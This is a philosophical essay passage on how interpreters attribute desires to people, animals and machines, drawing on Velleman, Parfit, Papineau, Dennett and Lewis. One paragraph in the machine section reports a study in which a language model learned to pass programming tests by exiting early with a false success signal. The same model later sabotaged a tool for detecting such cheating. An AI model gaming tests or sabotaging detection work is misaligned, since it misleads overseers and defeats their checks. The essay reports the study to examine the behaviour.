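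Velleman objects that young children want things long before they have any idea of what is worth wanting. Adults have to teach them that idea, and do so by disciplining the desires the children already have. A defender could answer that the child need not think "this is good," because the desire itself might be a way of regarding something as good, as a belief is a way of regarding something as true. However, we also regard things as true when we fantasize about them or assume them for the sake of argument. Belief differs from these, according to Velleman, because we adjust it to the evidence, which is why you can't believe that you are five inches taller than you are, even though you can assume it.

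Velleman finds nothing similar in desire. We do adjust our desires to what seems attainable, since we can only wish for, not desire, what we know to be impossible. But we can want things that we think are bad. One of Velleman's examples is Satan in *Paradise Lost*, who cries, "Evil be thou my Good." Anscombe had suggested that Satan rejects the good to keep his liberty. Velleman replies that this would make him "a rather sappy Satan," because he would still be pursuing something good. A more ordinary example is a man in despair who smashes crockery. He isn't trying to feel better, and if he thought that smashing plates would be good for him, he would deliberately not do it.

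Archer (2013), in *The Rational Significance of Desire*, is even more skeptical of desires as guides. He argues that a desire is a way of selecting one action over another, but that we have good reason to think it is no more rational than tossing a coin. If so, the cook's desire would lead him to add the sage but would not justify adding it.

Other philosophers compare desire to perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. Something might likewise look good to a person who knows it isn't. This would fit a case in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do* (Shaw 2021). Tom loves chocolate and wants a slice of a rather dry cake because of its chocolate coating. A scientist then alters him so that contact with the chocolate will hurt and cancel any pleasure, and tells him so. Tom now believes that the coating counts against eating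 the cake, but he still feels like having some when he looks at it.

Shaw, who explains such desires partly by their biological function, uses Tom's case to argue against the view that a desire is a belief about what one has reason to do. A rational person would have given up that belief when the scientist explained the situation. Another version of the view says that a desire is an *appearance* of goodness, which could survive the explanation, just as two equal lines can still look unequal after we measure them. But an interpreter who accepts this version can no longer expect Tom's desires to follow his evidence.

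### Desires that reason forbids, permits and requires

Even if we could say which desires are rational, Stich's three people would still be difficult to interpret. Jones is a successful writer who wants to die, Smith wants chocolate despite his allergy, and Brown wants the desert spider. Because an ideally rational agent would have only the desires it ought to have, Stich concludes that anyone who adopted Dennett's idealized notion of desire could not say that Jones wants to die or that Brown wants the spider.

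If Stich is right that the desires of Jones and Smith are irrational, reason forbids them. But there may be nothing wrong with Smith's craving itself, since Parfit thinks that wanting to eat something because you like its taste cannot be irrational. Smith's preference for a minute of chocolate over a week without hives is much stranger. Hume thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is the lesser good, so he would not have called even this preference contrary to reason.

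How we should judge Smith also depends on what he believes. Parfit (2001) distinguishes what we have reason to want, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for us to want, which depends on our beliefs. If the wrapper contained harmless carob, Smith would have no reason to avoid the bar, but it would still be rational for him to want to avoid it.

Stich does not say why Jones wants to die, so the case is hard to judge. Parfit discusses couples who supposedly wanted to die at their happiest point, before their happiness could fade, and he does not find this clearly irrational. A man whose desire to die came from a depression that treatment would lift would be in a very different position.

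Reason neither forbids nor requires Brown's desire to collect spiders. Suppose Brown has one of 1,000 equally common hobbies, and reason forbids 50 of them. Learning that his desires are rational raises the probability that he collects spiders from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 950. So the fact that reason permits an interest in spiders is almost no evidence that Brown has one.

A requirement may also be too general to help us attribute particular desires. Perhaps reason requires everyone to care about something besides their own comfort. Brown could meet this requirement by caring about collecting spiders, and his neighbor by caring about singing in a choir, but we could not tell from the requirement alone who cares about which.

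Even if reason required two particular desires, it might not settle how strong they should be. Suppose a woman ought to care both about avoiding a painful operation and about her brother's life, and that donating bone marrow would raise his chance of survival by 0.1. If his life matters to her 100 times as much as avoiding the operation, donating has an expected utility of (0.1 × 100) − 1 = 9, compared with 0 for refusing, so she will donate. If it matters only five times as much, donating has an expected utility of (0.1 × 5) − 1 = −0.5, so she will refuse. We might think less of her for refusing, but it is hard to say how little she would have to care about his life, relative to avoiding the operation, to be irrational.

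### Whether people want what they ought to want

Suppose reason requires at least one basic desire, the desire to avoid future agony. To conclude that the stranger on the train has this desire, we also need the premise that people mostly want what they ought to want. Nearly everyone does want to avoid agony, but we know that from living among people. To test whether what people ought to want is by itself a good guide to what they do want, we need a supposed requirement that doesn't simply match what we already know about them.

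The preference for putting off pain is a good test. Parfit reports that many writers consider it irrational to care less about a pain because it is further in the future. If they are right, a patient ought to mind next month's toothache as much as today's. An interpreter who relied on the bridging premise would expect him to accept a small pain at the dentist's now to avoid a larger one later. But Parfit describes the bias toward the near as extremely common, so she would often be wrong. If those writers are mistaken and reason permits the bias, she has no requirement on which to base a prediction. Either way, she would have to observe the patient to learn how heavily he discounts the future.

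Relying on the bridging premise could be dangerous in Jones's case. A friend who reasoned that Jones had every reason to live, and therefore must want to, would fail to notice that he needed help.

Evidence tends to correct false beliefs, as the barrier corrects a robot that thinks the bridge is open, but it is less clear what would correct a mistaken basic desire. Tom's excellent evidence about the chocolate changed his beliefs but did not remove his desire to eat the cake. The person in Hume's example stops longing for the fruit when he learns the truth about it, but he wanted it only because he thought it would taste good, and his desire for things that taste good is as strong as ever.

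### Learning from pleasure and pain

In "Learning as an Inherent Dynamic of Belief and Desire," a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's book, Peter Railton makes the strongest case that experience can correct basic desires. On his account, a desire includes a favorable feeling about something, which moves us to pursue it and leads us to expect that getting it will be rewarding. If it turns out worse than we expected, the feeling weakens and we become less inclined to pursue it again. Similarly, believing something with confidence leads us to expect certain observations, and we become less confident if they do not occur.

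A formula that psychologists use to model learning from reward puts the idea in a simple form:

V′ = V + α × (r − V)

Here V is how rewarding someone expects an experience to be, r is how rewarding it actually is, and V′ is her new expectation. The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a woman wants to play the violin for its own sake. Her V is 8, but r is only 2 for each lesson. If α is 0.5, V will fall to 5 after one lesson, 3.5 after two and 2.75 after three. Her feeling about the violin moves closer to what playing it is like for her.

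If people learn in this way, the man in Parfit's example should not stay indifferent for long. He is unconcerned about future Tuesdays, so his V starts at 0. But he minds pain normally once Tuesday comes, so r might be −10. After one painful Tuesday V would be −5, and after two it would be −7.5. This may partly explain why nobody has met anyone like him. Street's Indy would not change, because his Tuesdays are no worse than he expects.

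A follower of Hume could say that the violinist wanted pleasure all along and has merely learned that the violin does not provide it. On this view, the lessons corrected a belief about means, as in the case of the fruit. But this explanation seems too complicated for a baby who grabs a slice of lemon, tastes it and never reaches for one again. The baby wanted the lemon and now doesn't, and probably never had a belief about how to get pleasure.

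A more serious difficulty is that this kind of learning does not lead everyone to the same desires. Everyone who sees the barrier down comes to believe that the bridge is closed. But if two people take up the violin with the same hopes, and the lessons are worth 2 to one and 9 to the other, their desires will diverge, though neither has made a mistake. Railton's account therefore supports the premise that people mostly want what they find rewarding. Few people would guess that Brown finds spiders rewarding, and we would have to know what he does find rewarding to apply this premise to him.

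The timing of rewards matters too. Smith tastes the chocolate at once, but the hives come later. If he learns more from immediate pleasure than from delayed punishment, every bar he eats will strengthen his craving. Some desires are for things we will never experience. A man who wants his grandchildren to prosper after his death will be neither pleased nor disappointed by how they fare.

Experience teaches nearly everyone to want some things. Almost anyone who has touched a hot stove wants to avoid that pain in future, so we can safely attribute this desire to the stranger on the train. But this relies on human skin and nerves responding to heat in much the same way, and a creature with a different body might learn to like touching the same stove.

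## Biological needs and design purposes as grounds for attributing desires

Suppose we land on a distant planet and find things that move about, multiply, decay and react to their surroundings, but are otherwise nothing like us. Dennett, in a passage Fodor and Lepore quote, says that if natural selection has operated there, we can expect these creatures to respond appropriately to common events around them. We could suppose that they need energy and ought to want whatever supplies it, even though we could not rely on what we know about human skin and nerves.

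Dennett's rule for desires in *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* has the same basis. As Stich quotes it, a system ought to have certain desires "given its biological needs and the most practicable means of satisfying them."

If the rule worked, it would give us a specified goal for every living thing. Unlike the courier robot, a frog has no makers who can tell us its goal. But if we could infer that goal from the frog's needs, we could then work out what the frog ought to believe.

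An organism can need something without wanting it, though. An oak needs water but has no desires. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C long before anyone had heard of it, and no interpreter should have said that they wanted it. The rule therefore requires some connection between what a creature needs and what it wants, and natural selection is the obvious candidate. Shaw finds it very plausible that we have the desires we do because such desires led our ancestors to do what helped them survive and reproduce.

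### How selection could fix what a desire is for

Some philosophers use this history to explain what a desire is for. We can't tell this just from what the desire brings about, because desires also have unintended results, as Papineau points out in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*. A man's desire for ice cream may leave him with sticky fingers and no money for the bus, though he wanted neither.

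Papineau holds that a desire is for whatever effect it has the biological purpose of producing. He defines purpose without mentioning anyone's intentions. The purpose of A is to do B if A exists now because a past process of selection favored things that do B. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts today because of the pumping. Similarly, hunger makes animals both eat and quarrel, but if only the eating helped their ancestors survive, hunger is a desire to eat.

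Selection can also happen within one lifetime. A pigeon that gets food when it presses a bar will press it more often, and Papineau counts this kind of learning as selection. Without it, the theory would not cover desires that nobody is born with.

On Papineau's account, we have to know what a desire is for before we can say what a belief is about. Suppose a thirsty animal turns left whenever its brain is in a certain state, and turning left gets it water only if there is a pool on the left. Papineau would identify the state as the belief that there is a pool on the left, because that is the condition under which acting on it satisfies the animal's thirst. We could not identify the belief this way without knowing that the animal wanted water.

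Other philosophers emphasize different parts of the history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use a signal, and asks what the signal had to correspond to for those systems to do their job. Fred Dretske looks at what a signal has the function of indicating. He was worried by certain ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which guide them down toward mud with little oxygen. If somebody uses a bar magnet to lead them up to their deaths, we could equally say that their magnets wrongly indicated low oxygen or that they correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Dretske suggested in 1986 that a signal has a definite meaning only in a creature that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing.

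Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, reports that Dretske would use beliefs and desires to explain only behavior that an animal has learned. On this view, a young frog snapping at its first fly would not want anything. Fodor objected that there is no sharp line between when an animal is learning what a signal means and when the meaning is settled. Dennett adds that if learning can give a state a purpose during an animal's life, then natural selection can do the same over the life of a species.

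### The frog and the lead pellet

If someone tosses a lead pellet past a frog, the frog may snap at it and swallow it. This case became standard after a 1959 paper by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues on the signals a frog's eye sends to its brain. Philosophers have mostly asked whether the eye or the brain made a mistake, but we can also ask what the frog wanted.

The frog may have wanted a fly, in which case it mistook the pellet for one and its desire is still unsatisfied. If it wanted a small dark moving object, it made no mistake and got what it wanted. Or it may have wanted to relieve its hunger, and snapped because it took the pellet for something that would help.

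The second reading is suspiciously convenient, because it would let us count anything the frog swallows as what it wanted. Dennett notes that we can always avoid attributing error to the frog's eye in a similar way, by taking its signal to mean something less specific, such as "fly or pellet or dark moving spot."

In his notes on Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1990) wrote of the frog that "you can have it however you like," but that attributing a desire to satisfy its hunger explains more about the frog than treating it as an eater of dark objects. For example, a desire to satisfy hunger, unlike a taste for dark objects, explains why the frog would ignore dark objects after a large meal. McCarthy did not compare hunger with a desire for flies, but the same test would also favor hunger, because a frog that wanted flies for their own sake would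 have no reason to stop eating them when it was full.

The result of the test depends on how frogs behave. Suppose a frog could get food only by flicking its tongue at dark spots, and a full stomach switched this reflex off. Bennett would treat it like the sea creature with the waving tentacles and attribute no desire for food. The case for hunger is stronger if the frog also hunts in other ways and uses all of these methods less after a meal.

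McCarthy also suggested asking how we would redesign the frog for a pond full of lead pellets. We could improve its eye, or leave the eye alone and have the brain reject some of what the eye detects. If the second design is better, he thinks we should call the mechanism in the eye a detector of dark objects. We may already have the answer if frogs' brains now reject some of the spots their eyes detect.

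Choosing between the readings by looking at the frog's ancestry is harder. Suppose every small dark moving thing in an ancestral pond was a fly. A frog that snapped at flies and a frog that snapped at dark things would have caught the same meals and left equally many descendants. But if the flies had been indigestible, snapping at them would not have spread, and if the dark things had been nourishing beetles, snapping at them would have spread just as well. So the habit spread because it brought in nourishment, and a theory like Papineau's seems to imply that the frog wants to be nourished.

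But being nourished is different from no longer being hungry. Suppose a frog feels full after swallowing enough lead. It will sit still and starve, as we would expect if it wanted to stop feeling hungry, but not if it wanted nourishment. Anything that made the frog's ancestors feel full also nourished them, so there was no selection pressure to separate the two.

In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor describes a series of steps for explaining behavior. We can explain the frog's behavior first by its effects on fitness, then by what the behavior is for, and then by the content of the frog's attitudes. The frog full of lead is a reason to hesitate before the last step, because snapping is for getting nourishment even if nourishment is not what the frog wants.

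### What "Mother Nature" had in mind

Dennett does not expect history to settle every question of this kind. He gives the example of a vending machine device that accepts US quarters and is moved to Panama, where the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight and size because American mints struck them from the same stock. In the United States, accepting a Panamanian coin was a mistake. But if a Panamanian soft-drink company chose the device because it would accept the local coins, accepting a US quarter is now the mistake, even though nothing inside the device has changed.

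Dennett thinks the same is true of living things. Natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he says we cannot tell what an organ is for without asking "what Mother Nature had in mind," that is, without treating natural selection as if it chose designs for reasons. He holds that when the evidence supports two answers equally well, there is no fact about which is right. On this view, there might be no fact about whether the frog desires flies or food.

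Fodor and Lepore find the appeal to Mother Nature puzzling. Forests prevent soil from washing away, and we could tell a story in which Father Erosion wants to carry off the soil and the Tree Fairy wants to stop him. But the story cannot make it true that forests are *for* preventing erosion. If ecology supports that claim, its support doesn't depend on the fairy. Fodor and Lepore think the same is true of Mother Nature and the purposes of frogs.

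Dennett has also called beliefs and desires "idealized fictions," which makes it hard to see how they could have an evolutionary history. Fodor and Lepore point out that nothing could have selected the unicorn's horn for any purpose, because there were no unicorns. Papineau likewise objects that natural selection cannot favor things that do not exist.

In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan examines why she and Dennett disagree although both take natural selection seriously. Dennett treats the intentional stance as more basic than the design stance, so an interpreter always has some freedom in deciding what a creature's purposes are. Fodor and Lepore count Millikan and Dretske among those who think there is a fact about what selection favored.

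### Whether history makes the attribution empirical

If it is a matter of fact, Fodor and Lepore further object that whether a creature evolved, and whether its way of thinking helped its ancestors survive, are questions for biologists. If the answers show that its beliefs are mostly true, we have learned this from evidence. Their argument is about true beliefs, but it applies equally to the probity principle, which concerns desires. So if we conclude from a frog's ancestry that it wants food, our attribution is empirical.

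A species' survival does not show that each of its traits helped. Fodor and Lepore illustrate the faulty inference with the argument that, since sheep are stupid and are products of selection, selection must have favored their stupidity. Anyone who infers the purpose of a particular desire from the survival of frogs has to show that the desire contributed to that survival.

The best reply is that a function sets a standard that a creature can fall short of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joe, whose pineal gland cannot secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still the gland's function, which is why we can say that something is wrong with it. Biologists had to discover this function by observation, but a doctor who knows it can say what Joe's gland ought to do before she examines him. Similarly, someone who has learned the rules of chess from a book or a teacher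 can work out what a stranger ought to believe about her rook. Learning the standard from experience does not make normative attribution empirical.

This is a good answer to the objection that history leaves no room for an "ought." However, because Joe's gland can fail to meet the standard, the doctor can't infer from the standard alone that the gland works. She also has to know that most glands work, which is the bridging premise again, and she knows this because people have examined many glands. Similarly, a patient who has lost her appetite needs food, and in the biological sense she ought to be hungry, but a nurse who inferred that she *was* hungry would miss a symptom.

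Functional theories of content do not solve this problem. Papineau's theory can explain why hunger is a desire for food, but it does not imply that everyone who needs food is hungry.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of functional theories may all agree that a claim about something's function does not entail that anything ought to happen without another premise. Shaw adds one by assuming that we have prudential reasons to eat, drink and meet our other basic biological needs. That seems reasonable for eating and drinking. But a Pacific salmon dies after it swims upstream and spawns, so although its urge to swim upstream serves its function, it is hard to believe that following the urge is good for the salmon.

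Stich considers whether Dennett could avoid the need for a bridging premise by *defining* the attitudes a creature ought to have as those that selection favored. It would then be true by definition that evolved creatures believe and want what they ought to, except when they malfunction. But logic and decision theory would no longer help us work out which attitudes those are, since selection sometimes favors ways of thinking that violate them. We would have to study the creature's body, surroundings and ancestry in detail, and the intentional stance was supposed to be useful when we could not do that.

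### Whether animals want what selection favored

Stich asks, "Should I want to father as many offspring as possible? Should the frog?" If a creature ought to want whatever natural selection favors, both answers seem to be yes. We can therefore test the bridging premise by asking whether animals do want as many offspring as possible.

People mostly seem not to aim directly at passing on their genes. Papineau says we aim instead at "such relatively short-term goals as warmth, sex and chocolate ice-cream." He thinks this is probably because our ancestors could not have worked out which of their actions would lead to the most descendants. Wanting sex and warmth was easier and usually had the same result.

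To show that this is a fact about how we are built, Papineau imagines "super-rational" beings who have no desires except to pass on their genes. They would eat chocolate only when it helped them reproduce, whereas we go on eating it after we learn it is making us fat. Similarly, people who use contraception want sex when they do not want a child, and an animal can want to mate without knowing where its young come from.

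Food's contribution to survival explains why frogs get hungry, but a frog can want food without wanting to survive. Dennett's derivation of the desires for food and sex from desires for survival and procreation therefore fails for frogs. An interpreter who attributes a desire for offspring to every animal that mates confuses the reason the desire to mate exists with what the animal wants.

Soon after hatching, a cuckoo chick tries to roll any other eggs out of the nest, which removes its rivals for the foster parents' attention. If an adult did something similar, we would suspect a plan, but Dennett says that the chick surely has no inkling of what its behavior is for. He distinguishes the chick's own reasons from "free-floating" ones, which explain why a behavior evolved but which the animal need not grasp. He leaves open how far the reason for rolling out the eggs is also the chick's. If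 it is entirely free-floating, we would be wrong to attribute to the chick a desire to be rid of rivals, even though its behavior gets rid of them.

Some desires make a creature less likely to pass on its genes. Papineau describes a man called Cuthbert Coward, who would far rather stay unscratched than win a battle. By running away he loses the spoils, which might have helped him raise more children. Papineau suggests that natural selection may have compensated for such desires by disposing people to believe that they will not be hurt, even when they probably will. If he is right, an interpreter who judged Cuthbert's desires by biological standards and his beliefs by his evidence would wrongly conclude that he cared more about the spoils than about being scratched, and that he knew the danger.

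Shaw accepts that people acquire basic desires that have nothing to do with biological needs, such as the desire to accumulate money, take drugs or visit Mars. One explanation he mentions, from Timothy Schroeder, is that we are born wanting things such as food and warmth, and acquire new desires by learning from reward. Our capacity to acquire desires might then have a biological function even when a particular desire does not. This could be true of Brown, the spider collector, though we could not work out what he collects from the function of that capacity.

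The bridging premise is much safer for hunger, thirst and the avoidance of injury. An animal that lacked these would soon die, so most animals we meet will have them in some form. Even on the distant planet, we could reasonably expect creatures that move about to seek a source of energy, but we could not infer what attracts them to it. If their ancestors found it by following warmth, rather than a smell or a color, they might now want warmth for its own sake and seek it even where there is no energy.

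### What a machine's makers wanted

We can often ask an artifact's makers what they built it to do, but a system that learns may end up pursuing something else. Dennett imagines someone who builds a robot to protect her while she hibernates until 2401. The robot has to make its own plans while she sleeps, and another robot might persuade it to give up her mission for a different one. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks where cheating was possible. The tasks called for working programs, but training rewarded the model for passing the tests, and it learned to pass some of them by making the program exit early with a signal that the grading software counted as success. When the researchers later asked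 it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. If we attributed desires to the model based on its assigned tasks, we would expect it to want working programs and an effective detector. Its behavior counts against that, but does not settle whether it wanted to pass tests for its own sake or as a means to something else.

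## Taking the interpreter's own values as the standard

When we can't infer a person's desires from her needs or from anyone's plans for her, we often start by assuming that she wants what we would want in her place. If we see a stranger running toward a train, we suppose that she wants to catch it, because we would want that if we were running toward it. Lewis made this habit part of a theory of what it is to have beliefs and desires.

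### Solving for Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system but nothing about his mind. We know how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and what every particle in his body is doing. We also know his physical history and what would have happened if things had been different. The problem is to work out from this what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean.

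Nobody could do this in practice, but Lewis was asking how the physical facts about Karl determine his attitudes, not how to get to know people. He assumed that these facts do determine them, as far as anything does, so two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believed or wanted.

Lewis's solution was a set of six principles that an interpretation of Karl must more or less satisfy. Four concern Karl's language. The other two are the rationalization principle and the principle of charity, and Lewis preferred to apply these two before trying to understand anything Karl says.

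According to the rationalization principle, the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. In Lewis's decision-theoretic version, Karl's behavior should have the highest expected utility, by his own credences and utilities, of all the ways he could have behaved at that moment. But more than one set of beliefs and desires can satisfy the principle. If Karl raises his arm, he might want to vote and believe that a vote is under way, or he might want a taxi and believe that one is coming.

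The principle of charity narrows the choice by requiring us to represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and "desiring what he ought to desire." Lewis answered that, in our opinion, Karl ought to want what we want, or perhaps what we would want in his position. He expected the objection that this is only our opinion, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

Dennett counted Lewis as an ally who also favored normative principles over projective ones. But taking the interpreter's own values as the standard turns the normative principle for desires into a projective one, because we decide what Karl ought to want by asking what we want ourselves.

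### One inductive method and one set of values

A crude version of charity would give Karl our own beliefs and desires wherever the other principles allowed it. Lewis thought it more charitable to allow for mistakes that Karl's life may have led him into. In his refined version, there must be a single inductive method, M, which leads from evidence to beliefs, and a single system of basic values, V, which leads from beliefs to desires. Both must work for Karl as well as for us:

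M(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs, and M(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

V(our beliefs) ≈ our desires, and V(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires

Suppose we take aspirin for headaches, while Karl grew up in a village where everyone chewed willow bark. He has seen bark work and has never heard of aspirin, so M assigns him the belief that bark relieves headaches. He shares our basic desire to be free of pain, so V assigns him an instrumental desire for bark. We have attributed an unfamiliar desire to him while supposing that he differs from us only in his evidence.

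The scheme is less helpful with unfamiliar *basic* desires. The physical record contains Karl's evidence, including all the light that ever reached his eyes and every sound he heard, so his beliefs can differ from ours in ways we can predict. But V depends only on Karl's beliefs, so if he believes what we believe, he must want what we want. Brown, the spider collector, might have a neighbor who knows just as much about spiders. If we applied the scheme strictly, we would have to conclude that both men want to collect them or that neither does.

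Lewis knew that tastes differ, which is partly why he wrote "approximately." Karl's training may have affected his basic values. For example, he may or may not have learned "to like raw eel." The record includes Karl's training, down to every meal he has eaten, but we lack a rule for inferring his values from it. Lewis said that if common sense supplied such a rule, we could build it into a better version of the principle, and that otherwise we should ignore the effects of training and apply the principle less strictly.

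Karl's behavior can then correct our first guess. Suppose we would rather eat a cheese sandwich than raw eel, and we assume that Karl would too. Every day, he walks past a sandwich stall to buy eel at the same price. We could keep our assumption by supposing that he mistakes the eel for something else. But he can see it and has eaten it a hundred times, and anyone who learned from evidence as we do would know by now what it was. So we conclude that he likes eel. We no longer assume that Karl shares our tastes, but we still assume that he shares our inductive method.

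### Davidson's charity and Grandy's humanity

Lewis quotes Davidson's 1970 remark that we should look for a theory on which a person is consistent, a believer of truths and "a lover of the good." Davidson added that we have to judge all this by our own standards.

Desires had a smaller part in Davidson's theory than this remark suggests. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, traces the principle to W. V. Quine's advice that if a foreigner seems to be asserting something startlingly false, the translator has probably misunderstood. Davidson later divided his own version into a principle of coherence, that we should find a speaker largely rational in thought and action, and a principle of correspondence, that we should find her beliefs largely true. An interpreter could follow both and still attribute to someone a consistent and well-informed love of cruelty, unless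 practical rationality also covers ultimate ends, which Ludwig notes is controversial. In the method Lewis sketched based on Davidson's work, the interpreter uses charity only to make a first guess about Karl's desires, then revises it in light of his behavior.

In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed a "principle of humanity," under which we should interpret a person so that the connections among their beliefs, desires and surroundings are as similar as possible to our own. This allows us to attribute false beliefs. Suppose Smith picks up a carob bar in a chocolate wrapper. We know that it is carob, so crude charity would lead us to say that Smith believes this too. Grandy's principle would lead us to say that he mistakes it for chocolate, as we would have in his place.

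The principle also helps us attribute some unusual desires. A woman who lived through a famine as a child may fill her house with tinned food. We don't want a house full of tins, but we might after such a childhood. To apply the principle here, we have to know how a famine would have changed us. Those of us who have never gone hungry may guess wrong, so asking people who have lived through a famine would be safer.

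### Perverse attitudes that fit the evidence

In 1974, Lewis left open how far his principles would settle Karl's attitudes. He added that if anyone proved that two conflicting interpretations could satisfy all the principles perfectly, this would only show that some principles were missing. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that such conflicts are easy to produce if we rely only on what he called principles of fit.

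An interpretation fits Karl if, whatever evidence he received, he would then do what the attributed beliefs and desires recommend. This includes evidence he never gets. As Elliott points out in *Radical Misinterpretation*, Karl may be afraid of clowns even if the circus never comes to town.

Suppose Karl can send money to a distant village and will never hear what happened to it. If he sends it, the villagers may thrive, or thieves may use the money to buy weapons and attack them. Everything that Karl will ever see or do is the same in either case. Here are two interpretations of him:

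| If Karl sends the money | Kind Karl's credence | Kind Karl's utility | Cruel Karl's credence | Cruel Karl's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The villagers thrive | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | −10 |
| Thieves attack them | 0.1 | −10 | 0.9 | 10 |

Sending the money has an expected utility of (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −10) = 8 on the first interpretation and (0.1 × −10) + (0.9 × 10) = 8 on the second. If keeping the money is worth 0, both Karls will send it. One expects to help the villagers and wants to, while the other expects to get them attacked and hopes to. Watching Karl for the rest of his life would not help us decide between them, because the swap affects only outcomes that make no difference to what he observes or does.

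Lewis concluded that we also need principles of charity or humanity, which favor attitudes that we would consider reasonable for someone who had lived Karl's life. These principles exclude the cruel Karl and bizarrely complicated desires. Lewis's example of such a desire is a basic desire for a long life or, if one was born on a Monday, for a life lasting an even number of weeks. If Karl was born on a Tuesday and knows it, this desire would make him look before crossing the road, just as an ordinary desire for a long life would.

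Lewis thought this preference for ordinary contents is part of what makes a state a desire for one thing and not another, because without it there would be no fact about what anyone wants. He denied that it rests on a discovery about human psychology. Someone could still have a bizarre desire, but they would have to say or think something that made the ordinary interpretation fit badly.

This is a strong argument that behavior and evidence alone can't settle what people want. But an interpreter who has excluded every bizarre desire still has many to choose from. Wanting to collect spiders is no more complicated than wanting to collect stamps, so she can't tell from this principle which Karl wants to collect.

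### Reasons in place of the interpreter's opinion

Robert Williams and Adam Pautz have each developed Lewis's theory by saying more about which attitudes are reasonable. In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams distinguishes structural rationality (how well a person's attitudes fit together) from substantive rationality (how well she responds to good reasons). He holds that the correct interpretation is the one that does best at making her rational in both senses.

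In a symposium on Williams's 2020 book, *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Pautz (2021) illustrates the theory with Sally, an early human who has no language. She sees a ripe tomato and picks it. Her action would make structural sense if she took the tomato for a lump of mud and wanted to eat mud. But she sees a red, round thing, which gives her a reason to believe that it is a tomato, and wanting to eat a tomato seems more reasonable than wanting to eat mud.

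According to Buchanan and Dogramaci's *Representation and Rationality*, Williams's book also allows rationality to include moral demands. This could explain why, when Stich's boy at the lemonade stand gives two cents too little in change, we ordinarily assume that he made an arithmetic mistake rather than that he cheated. An interpreter who counts dishonesty as a failure of rationality has a reason to prefer that explanation. However, she would have the same reason to think that a practiced swindler had made an honest mistake, at least until he had shortchanged a few more people. We trust the boy more than the swindler because of what we know about children and swindlers.

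In *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory* (2021), Pautz argues that reasons come from conscious experience. Severe pain, for example, gives someone a basic reason to want it to stop. He imagines a rock flying toward Karl, who jumps aside. We could interpret Karl as thinking that the rock is moving away, wanting it to hit him on the head, and believing that jumping aside will magically make it turn around. Pautz rejects this interpretation because Karl can see the rock coming, and because wanting it to hit his head is unreasonable. He accepts that if Karl regularly acted against the evidence of his senses, we would have to attribute some irrational beliefs to him.

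Pautz thinks the link between pain and wanting it to stop is necessary, because painful experiences by their nature provide reasons, and desires tend to follow reasons. If he is right, we could expect this desire in any creature that feels pain, however little it resembles us. A tendency to want what one has reason to want would be part of what desires are, so we would not need a separate premise linking reasons to desires. But this would only be a tendency, and we would first have to know that the creature was in pain.

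### Two Karls and an emerald

Buchanan and Dogramaci object to the idea, supposedly shared by Lewis, Williams and Pautz, that Karl's beliefs and desires are the ones that make him most rational overall, given the evidence of his senses and his dispositions to act. They argue that this idea fails whether or not his evidence settles exactly what he should believe.

Permissivists hold that the same evidence can make more than one set of beliefs rational. If they are right, the argument goes as follows:

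1. Karl has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry. His evidence permits him to believe that the next one will be green, and also permits him to have no opinion.
2. Karl can do whatever his evidence permits here. So there could be a bold Karl who believes that the emerald will be green and a cautious Karl who doesn't.
3. The two Karls have the same evidence.
4. They could also have all the same dispositions to act. Both love green emeralds and blue ones, and both go looking for the next one. The bold Karl is after a green emerald, while the cautious Karl goes partly because it might be blue.
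5. If evidence, action and rationality determined what Karl believes, two Karls with different beliefs would have to differ in their evidence or their dispositions. These two do not, so something else must determine what they believe.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Suppose the bold Karl has credence 0.95 that the emerald is green, the cautious Karl has credence 0.7, and both give the rest to blue. If a green emerald and a blue one are each worth 10 to both men, both will value finding the emerald at 10. But suppose they have also often watched a trader hand out meals. People holding a green token get a meal whenever the next emerald out of the quarry is green, while people holding a white token get a meal on eight days out of ten, whatever the emerald's color. If the trader lets each Karl take one token, the bold Karl should take the green one and the cautious Karl the white one.

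Buchanan and Dogramaci don't let their opponents appeal to what Karl would do if he *believed* that green emeralds were worth more than blue ones, since that would use beliefs to explain beliefs. But they do allow facts about what Karl would do if he saw an ice cream. What he would do after watching the trader seems to be the same kind of fact.

We could make the two men choose alike by changing the cautious Karl's desires. He would have to enjoy a meal about 1.36 times as much as usual if the emerald was green, and a sixth as much if it was blue. His green token would then be worth 0.7 × 1.36, or about 0.95 of an ordinary meal, just as it is to the bold Karl. But it would be very odd for the color of a buried stone to affect how much someone enjoys dinner. Lewis could exclude this desire for the same reason as the desire that depends on being born on a Monday.

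Buchanan and Dogramaci also have a more general argument that doesn't depend on the two Karls behaving alike in every detail. Practical rationality, as they understand it, rules out only certain combinations of beliefs and desires. Whatever Karl does, we can therefore attribute either of the permitted beliefs to him, as long as we pair it with suitable desires. To resist this, Lewis's followers would need requirements on the desires themselves, and Buchanan and Dogramaci find it absurd that rationality could require anyone to want particular gemstones. They seem right about that, but a ban on bizarre desires would be enough to deal with the cautious Karl's dinners, and it wouldn't require anyone to want particular gemstones.

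### When the evidence permits only one set of beliefs

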